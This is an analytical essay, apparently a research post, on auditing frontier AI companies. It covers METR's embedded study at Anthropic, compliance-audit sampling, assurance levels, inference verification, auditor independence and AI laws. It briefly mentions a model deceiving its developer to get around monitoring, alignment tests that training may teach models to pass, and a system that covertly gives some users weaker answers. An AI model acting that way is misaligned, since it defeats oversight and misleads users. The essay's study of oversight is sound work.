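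METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On this version, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Brinsa, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure may be lower because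 Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Inside access affected even this fairly public measure. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. But the index may exaggerate the improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

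METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it considered this estimate very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into answering and individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

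METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would hold back progress in the next year, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. These changes are a good argument for long engagements, since METR might have published a different conclusion if it had left after two weeks.

### What readers have to take on trust

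METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a less careful company could use the details to catch up. But the same details would help readers judge how dangerous the acceleration is.

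METR says the public must now rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal". Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, at least in outline, but not much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of AI's share in the acceleration, or its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

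Trust is more of a problem because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Another expert might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same data, but the redactions prevent anyone else from analysing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report, which would at least let someone else check METR's judgement.

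Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic used the redactions to hide the conclusion that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the conclusion may not have been unwelcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

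A comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report better shows what an insider can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

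The public sentence may have matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out that the company thought it might already have passed the figure in its own threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this, but METR could, and it was free to say so. In its companion review, METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. Based on their report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

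Anthropic's newer terms for embedded evaluators might allow METR to publish more next time, since the company can now redact only narrow categories of non-public information. How much more depends on what those categories cover. When Anthropic announced the terms, it gave "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly. If it can still redact everything of that kind, METR's next study of research speed could lose much of the same evidence as the last one. McCandlish has also promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its research is progressing and where it stands against its policy. METR's team is unusually well placed to check that analysis, because it has already seen much of the data that outsiders haven't.

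## How a compliance audit would work

In a compliance audit, the auditor takes the company's safety framework as given and checks whether the company followed it. This is narrower than the work of embedded evaluators, who investigate open questions such as how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Compliance checks are routine in banking, aviation and nuclear power, and Homewood and colleagues work out how they could be done at AI companies. They note that by May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission a compliance audit.

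Homewood and colleagues expect staff to follow a safety framework more closely when they know an audit is coming. A good result could also reassure competitors. This matters because some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, define acceptable risk partly by what other developers release.

Suppose an outside firm audits how Anthropic applied its framework over one year.

### Turning promises into tests

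The auditor first has to decide which documents to audit against. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published under California's SB 53, covers cyberattacks. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, however, has no threshold for them. Anthropic also has a roadmap of safety goals that it doesn't consider hard commitments. The auditor and Anthropic should agree in writing which of these documents the audit will use, and which version of each applied on which date.

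The auditor then has to make each promise checkable. Grading the framework's sentences as they stand takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. For more ambitious reviews, Homewood and colleagues prefer to translate each promise into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures that reduce risk. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after a model's release. The controls, each of which an auditor can mark yes or no, include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

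But a company could do all of this and still have an inaccurate safety case. The company, or a firm it hires, would normally write the controls, so the auditor should be able to reject any set that is too easy to meet.

Some of the goals in Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*, show how much the audit work varies from clause to clause. One concerns Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

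| Clause | What the auditor would compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version | Deployment date, version used in training, publication date | Finding every internal deployment |
| Within six weeks of finishing an internal report on data retention, publish a new goal or announce that there won't be one | Date of the report, date of the announcement | Only Anthropic's files show when it finished the report |
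| Complete the alignment audit of certain internal models "within a reasonable period of time" after deployment | Deployment date, audit date | No figure for what is reasonable |

The data retention clause is easy to test. Anthropic says it finished the report on 29 March 2026, and it announced its decision 37 days later, on 5 May. The auditor would only need to see the report and the message used to send it to the company's leaders.

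The constitution clause needs more care because Anthropic reworded it in July 2026. The 90 days used to run from an internal update to the constitution and now run from the deployment of a model trained on it. If Anthropic changed the text internally in early January and deployed the model in early May, the deadline would be in early April under the old wording and early August under the new one.

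For the third clause, the auditor and Anthropic could agree on a number of days before the auditor opens any files. If they chose the number afterwards, both would know which one would produce a pass. If they don't agree on a number beforehand, the auditor should report that nobody can determine compliance with the clause, an option that Homewood and colleagues allow.

### Listing the decisions and drawing a sample

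Next the auditor needs a list of every decision the framework governs. At Anthropic these would include releasing a model, letting staff use one internally, judging whether it has crossed a threshold, and exempting a customer from the biology classifiers. Anthropic looked back at its "AI development and deployment decisions" in a risk report, which would be a starting point, but it did so in less than a page. According to the archived goals, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a model before its alignment audit is complete. The auditor would also want to see each of these approvals.

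Major decisions are few enough for an auditor to check one by one. A company might release a dozen models in a year, and one badly handled release could matter more than all the others. Sampling is more useful for frequent decisions, such as exemptions from a classifier, which could number in the thousands.

Suppose 2% of these decisions break the framework. The chance that 50 randomly drawn records contain no breach is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs 149 records, the smallest n for which 0.98^n is 0.05 or less.

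| Share of decisions that are breaches | Chance that 50 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

If the auditor reads 149 records and finds nothing, there could still be breaches. The result only makes a breach rate of 2% or more unlikely, and 2% of 5,000 decisions is 100 breaches. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them would need 299 records to have the same chance of finding one. (The figures assume a long list of decisions. If there were only 200, four of them breaches, 105 records would be enough.)

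The audit won't work if the company picks the records. If 20 of 1,000 decisions were breaches, a dishonest company could hand over the other 980 files and the auditor would find nothing wrong. An honest company can bias the sample too, because staff looking for good examples will tend to choose complete, tidy files. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a numbered list that the company can't change afterwards, and count a missing file as a failure unless there is a good explanation.

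Unrecorded decisions are a harder problem. Someone who skips a required review will often skip the form too, so breaches are more likely than other decisions to be missing from the list. If 20 of 1,000 decisions were breaches, a random sample of 149 from all 1,000 would include at least one breach about 96% of the time. If the company never recorded 15 of those breaches, a sample of 149 from the remaining 985 decisions would include one only 56% of the time. If it recorded none of them, an auditor who read the whole list would still find no breaches.

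To check whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from evidence that the decision-makers didn't write, such as logs of which models ran on the company's computers. If the logs show staff using a model in March, the list should include an approval from March or earlier. Complete logs would make this easier. Anthropic has promised them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027.

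### Interviews and live tests

Interviews help the auditor learn whether people worked the way the records suggest. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may also tell an outsider about problems they haven't raised with senior management. The auditor should choose the interviewees, starting with people involved in the sampled decisions. For a model release, these could be the person who ran the biology tests, the person who signed the approval, and someone who worked on the release but signed nothing.

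Employees may hold back information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or worry that talking would break a confidentiality agreement. Those who benefit financially from a release or a higher company valuation also have a reason not to report something that would delay the release. Managers may not want staff to talk either, because a record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could be used against it in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear rules on what staff should share with reviewers.

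Records and interviews cannot reveal a failure that nobody noticed, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers. An auditor could have found that gap by sending forbidden test requests through every route people use to reach the models, as long as the list of routes included the human feedback platforms.

Homewood and colleagues propose that the reviewer test a random selection of the controls for each objective. Some tests could involve live systems. For example, the reviewer could send a test alert on a Sunday night to see whether anyone responds, which they couldn't learn from reading the company's procedure for reporting emergencies.

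### Grading the findings and giving an opinion

One of Anthropic's archived goals shows why a simple pass or fail can be too crude. The company planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, and to thoroughly red-team its arguments that its models are aligned, both by 1 October 2026. On 19 October it reported that it had done the data check, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It said it had also red-teamed the arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended", and it then retired the goal.

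An auditor could grade each commitment as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. The red-teaming looks partially compliant. The data check is compliant if Anthropic promised to do it once, but arguably not if it promised to keep doing it. Anthropic disclosed all this itself, and an auditor should give it credit for that without raising the grade. The auditor should also record how serious each breach was, so that a late report doesn't count as much as a release without the required safeguards.

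Homewood and colleagues also describe a five-level maturity scale for grading how well a process works. A company that promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds would be at the lowest level if it made few or no forecasts. At the third level, which is often the target, it would forecast consistently and use the forecasts in its decisions. The scale is helpful for a company that wants to improve, but Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

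Financial auditors give one of four standard opinions: clean, qualified (with exceptions listed), adverse, or a disclaimer, which means they couldn't get enough evidence to form a view. A compliance auditor could give a separate opinion on each commitment, which would be more useful to readers than a single grade. In the hypothetical audit of Anthropic, the auditor might report no breaches among 149 randomly drawn classifier exemptions, partial compliance on red-teaming, and no view on whether the company audited its internal models within a reasonable time.

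The company might not publish any of the audit's findings. In the nuclear industry, a plant can announce that the operators' association, WANO, has reviewed it, but the findings stay confidential. Homewood and colleagues' least demanding option for AI companies is similar. A large accounting firm would check documents such as organisation charts and public statements against the wording of the company's safety framework. The company would announce that the review had happened, and it could release models without waiting for the result. Homewood and colleagues consider this a realistic first step for a leading company. The review might show the company which of its promises are too vague to test, but the public would learn almost nothing, and the company could still use the announcement to improve its reputation.

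In the most demanding option, technical experts would join the accounting firm and have access to monitoring systems and logs. The company would publish a summary of the results and delay certain actions, such as releases, until it complied in key areas. It would have to define those actions and areas in advance. Otherwise, it could see the findings and then decide that none of the failures was in a key area.

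The timing of an audit affects what it finds. Employees who know that the auditor comes every October may follow the rules most carefully in September. An audit before each major release would prompt that extra care when it matters most. Companies would probably resist, since the audit could delay the launch.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know a clean opinion's assurance level to interpret it. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. A paper published with the launch proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes level 1 as similar to the outside testing AI companies already use.

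| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on and off; a few internal documents | Found no glaring problems with this model | Gaps between documents and practice, other models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, full safety cases, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across several teams | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
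| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company kept to the rules even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

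AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which presumably include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

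The biggest change is between levels 2 and 3. At the lower two levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but has to assume that the company isn't deceiving them. The sampling calculation depends on the same assumption, because it is based on the company's list of decisions. At level 3, the auditor could compare that list with a full account of how the company used its computing power, which would make it much harder to hide a large training run.

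By this standard, METR's position inside Anthropic is probably between levels 2 and 3, because a level 3 auditor could examine anything and some information is off limits to METR.

Higher levels also cost more. AVERI roughly estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest AI companies, which may worry more about leaks. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of the bank Capital One. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging which files each one opens, and limiting each one's access to what their part of the review requires.

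### Proving which model ran

From level 2 upwards, the auditor must confirm that the model they tested is the one the company actually runs. Ordinary users can't check this. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider could replace an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. An auditor might instead worry that the company had tested a cautious checkpoint and released a different one.

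A company can identify a model without revealing its weights by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any number in the weights changes. The auditor can record the hash of the tested model and later compare it with the hash the company reports for the deployed one. But the company could report the tested model's hash while running a different model, so the auditor also needs proof that the reported hash was computed from the model that is running.

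Secure hardware is one source of proof. Some chips can run a program in encrypted memory and produce a signed statement of exactly what they loaded. Anthropic describes a design that uses such hardware to protect confidential data. In it, a small trusted program accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed, and the hardware proves that the trusted program itself is the right one.

Secure hardware could also allow audits when neither side trusts the other with its secrets. A company doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, and a biosecurity organisation may not want to hand over its test questions. Both could instead load their secrets into a protected machine that releases only the scores. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined presented technical approaches to audits in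 which neither side shares its secrets.

According to the same account, the auditor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Current systems offer limited protection against physical tampering, and they are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. They prove mathematically that a particular calculation took place, without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The obstacle is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposes a lighter method based on sampling. The workshop account gives a fairly hopeful view that proofs for frontier models will become fast enough for real-time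 use in the coming years.

Another approach is to rerun a sample of the model's recorded answers on a trusted machine and compare the results. If the company used a different model for 2% of answers, a random sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, provided the log was complete. The comparison is hard because the same model can give slightly different results when chips add numbers in a different order. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with these differences.

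Anthropic has also built a prototype. Its goal was "provable inference", which means signing a model's outputs so that they can be traced to a specific set of weights. On 19 October 2026 the company announced in its roadmap that the prototype worked on its production systems. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already revealed one rare, harmless error. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get the assurance it wants, and the old name suggested only one.

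Anthropic originally designed the project for its own assurance, to detect attackers who secretly modify a model. To use it in an audit, an outsider would need to hold the fingerprint of the tested model and run the check without relying on Anthropic's report of the result.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would leave most of an audit still to do. It would show that certain weights produced a certain answer, but not that the tests on those weights were any good or that the right person approved the release. It also wouldn't rule out that another model was running on other computers. And the auditor couldn't tell from a changed fingerprint whether the change mattered, since harmless and dangerous adjustments both alter the fingerprint.

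A useful proof would also have to cover the classifiers, hidden instructions and other software around the model, as well as its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a feature that Anthropic disclosed in June in the system card for Claude Fable. If a classifier detected that someone was using the model for frontier AI development, the system would silently perform worse. An auditor who verified only the weights could confirm that Fable was running and still not know that the system was deliberately giving some users weaker answers.

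### Is it too early to audit?

On 25 September 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued that much of the talk about verifying and auditing AI companies was "putting the cart before the horse". She calls auditing compliance with safety policies a valuable role for outsiders (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). But she thinks the science of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people lose control of AI systems, is too young to supply the standards auditors would need.

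She argues that there is no settled way to tell whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She also finds companies' public claims about this risk too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and says that no company's claims cover all the important questions. If she is right, an auditor could confirm everything a company had said and still not know whether its models were safe.

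Cotra would rather outsiders produced new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. They should publish as much of this evidence as possible, so other scientists don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. Companies could then copy methods that work for their competitors, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules before anyone has settled whether those rules are adequate. Checking whether Anthropic updated its constitution within 90 days, whether the right officer approved a release, or whether a classifier was running doesn't require a theory of loss of control. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly separates deciding what the rules should be from enforcing them.

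Audits could also produce some of the evidence Cotra wants. If an auditor found that a safeguard had been off for months, researchers would learn something about how such safeguards fail, even if they couldn't say how much the failure had raised the risk.

A compliance audit works well for commitments about deadlines, publications, approvals and safeguards that are either on or off. It works less well for capability thresholds. An auditor can check that the company ran the tests it promised and didn't change the pass mark afterwards, but can't determine whether the model crossed the threshold if the tests can't show it.

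The reply fails for promises about adequacy. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Anthropic now relies on strong arguments that a risk is acceptable. To judge whether either company complied, an auditor would have to decide how much safety is enough, which Cotra says the science can't yet answer. These clauses are among the most important in the frameworks, so a clean audit opinion on the deadlines could falsely reassure readers who took it to cover everything else.

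People who can do this work are also scarce. If METR's staff spent their time comparing dates on approval forms, they would have less time for the investigations Cotra describes. Checking those forms doesn't require METR's expertise, and an accounting firm could probably do it better. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence, and expresses doubt that the same organisation should necessarily do both.

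When compliance with a clause depends on a judgment of adequacy, an auditor can still check whether the company wrote its safety argument before making the decision, whether the people who were supposed to read it did so, and whether anyone objected. The auditor should then state in the opinion that they did not judge whether the argument was right.

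## Who appoints, pays and empowers the auditors

A skilled auditor with good access may still soften an opinion if the audited company decides whether to hire them again. AI companies currently choose their evaluators, set the terms of access and can decline to renew an arrangement. Some also pay the evaluators. For example, each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, and SecureBio's future access depends on what Anthropic thinks of its current review. Many findings are judgement calls, such as whether a problem is minor or significant, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may settle the doubtful ones in the company's favour without noticing.

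### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. Enron's proxy statement shows that it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

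In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal memo, they talked about Enron's dealings with partnerships run by its own finance chief, and about fees that might reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

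Andersen had good access to Enron. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. Working this closely helps an auditor understand a client's business, but it also makes the client's managers into colleagues. An embedded evaluator faces the same risk, even if the company pays it no fee.

Andersen's other clients should have given it a reason to protect its reputation, and losing any one client would not have ruined the firm. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office than to the firm as a whole, and the Houston partners made most of the decisions. Frontier AI evaluators are in a worse position than Andersen was, because they have only a handful of possible clients and those companies talk to each other.

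One scandal can't establish that fees cause bad audits, and Andersen's failure was partly due to Enron hiding some agreements from it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from a field experiment on pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

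The researchers changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. An auditor's opinion of an AI safety argument would also be harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney, but a second auditor could easily recheck whether a classifier was running or whether the right officer signed an approval.

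### Five ways to make an auditor more independent

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to refuse payment, but the company would still control access, which an AI evaluator may value more than money. The evaluator also has to find donors, who may have their own interests, such as shares in an AI company. And donations may not cover regular audits. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes AI audits, estimates that a moderate-assurance audit would cost at least $1 million, so annual audits of the twelve companies with safety frameworks would cost at least $12 million a year.

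AI companies could pay for audits through a pooled fund, so that none of them paid its own auditor directly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms, uses a version of this arrangement. Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron, and it collects fees from listed companies and brokers, though the companies still pay their own auditors directly. But if AI companies ran a pooled fund for audits through their own industry association, an evaluator who annoyed one member could still lose work from all of them.

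A regulator could assign auditors, as in Gujarat, instead of letting companies choose them. This is probably the most effective single remedy because it also removes the threat of dismissal, provided the company can't veto the assignment. The regulator would need a list of qualified auditors and enough expertise of its own to choose well. It would also have to vet the auditors for security, because companies would be opening their most sensitive systems to people they hadn't picked.

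Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can work for the same client. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years, and the European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten. An auditor who will have to leave has less reason to please the client, and a successor may find what the last one missed. But frontier AI has few evaluators to rotate between. A new evaluator would also have to start again, whereas METR's second study of research speed at Anthropic would benefit from what METR learned in the first.

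American auditors generally can't own shares in the companies they audit, and AI evaluators could easily adopt the same rule without a regulator. This has become more pressing now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, since an evaluator's report could move the price. Job prospects can also create a conflict of interest. People move often between AI companies and evaluation groups, and someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. After Enron, Congress addressed a similar problem in accounting by barring a firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top finance officers had just come from the audit team.

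Another American rule requires a listed company that dismisses its auditor to announce the dismissal and disclose recent disagreements. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. AI companies could promise the same for evaluators today, even if they kept control of appointments. They would then find it much harder to drop a critical evaluator quietly.

### Who does the work now

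METR relies mainly on donations, and its policy is not to take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models. Its largest publicly known grant, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme. METR does accept free use of models, as it did from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Nobody at METR personally profited from this, because the usage went into the investigation, but it made the investigation dependent on OpenAI's help.

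Commercial firms can grow faster because they can charge clients and raise money from investors. Irregular, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking abilities, announced $80 million in investment in September 2025. Faculty, one of Anthropic's new evaluators, belongs to Accenture, a consultancy that advises many large companies on adopting AI. A firm as large as Accenture can survive losing one client, but it may also want to sell other services to the companies it evaluates, as Andersen did.

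Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute don't need the companies' money, but they have mostly relied on the companies' permission to test their models. A government may also want AI companies to invest in its country.

Evaluators have begun to set standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR and Transluce, has published a standard on the minimum independence, access and transparency an outside evaluation should have. An evaluator can cite it when a company offers worse terms, but the company can still go to a less demanding evaluator.

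AVERI works on standards and policy for audits but doesn't conduct them. When it launched, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years. Some of the money came from current and former employees of AI companies. They gave as individuals, but any shares they hold in those companies would lose value if an audit went badly.

### What the law adds

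Laws can make some promises compulsory, but most of the new laws still let the company write the standard it must meet. The table compares two American state laws with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| | Who writes the standard | Who sees the evidence | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company, on subjects the law lists | The public sees redacted documents; a state emergency office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
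| New York, RAISE Act | The company, on subjects the law lists | The public sees the company's safety framework; the state receives incident reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act sets general duties, the Code gives detail, and the company sets its own risk levels | The European Commission, with at most a summary for the public | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

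SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its fullest requirements apply to companies that develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among other things, these companies must follow the frameworks they publish. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company redacts a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were honest. But the law doesn't require audits. An earlier draft would have required them annually from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

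SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report each case, though it might still have to give the state a summary of the risk.

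New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53, but it requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department has long experience of making companies hand over their records, but it has little experience with frontier models.

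Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits, which California removed, starting in 2028. The later start date gives auditors the time they need to train staff and agree on methods. Annual audits can still miss a model that a company develops, uses and replaces between two audits. And if the company can choose its auditor, it can look for a more agreeable one every year.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of those who check AI companies. SB 813 proposed that the state's Attorney General license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI models against them. In the 2025 text, a developer whose certified model injured someone could use the certificate as a defence in court. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The Attorney General could revoke a lax organisation's licence,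 so the scheme would depend on the Attorney General noticing lax certification. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with a way for the public to report misconduct. It would not have defined what a safe model is, but a regulator that wanted to assign auditors would first need a register.

### The European Commission's powers

Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary Code of Practice with input from companies and others. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has those duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

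Under the Code's safety chapter, companies send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The company chooses these evaluators, so the Code has the Andersen problem too.

Since August 2026, though, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules itself. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough to judge compliance, examine the model directly, including through its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, and fine a company that refuses to let them in. None of the American measures described above gives a public authority an equivalent power.

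The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

The Act's weakness is that it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a research model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. The public may also learn little, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets and the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their reports only when this is necessary to deal with the risk.

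### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four promises at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
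- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the controls too;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee is the most promising part of the Accord. After Enron, Congress made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor, so that managers couldn't punish the auditor for reporting bad news. The Accord's committee will receive the outside auditor's reports, but the four promises don't give it the power to hire or dismiss the auditor. They also don't require anyone to publish the findings, so a company could keep all four without outsiders learning anything new.

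Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the US accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no penalties, but such a promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. It would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. The Accord's signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. If one of them had no outside auditor a year later and still advertised its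 commitment, the FTC would have a plausible case.

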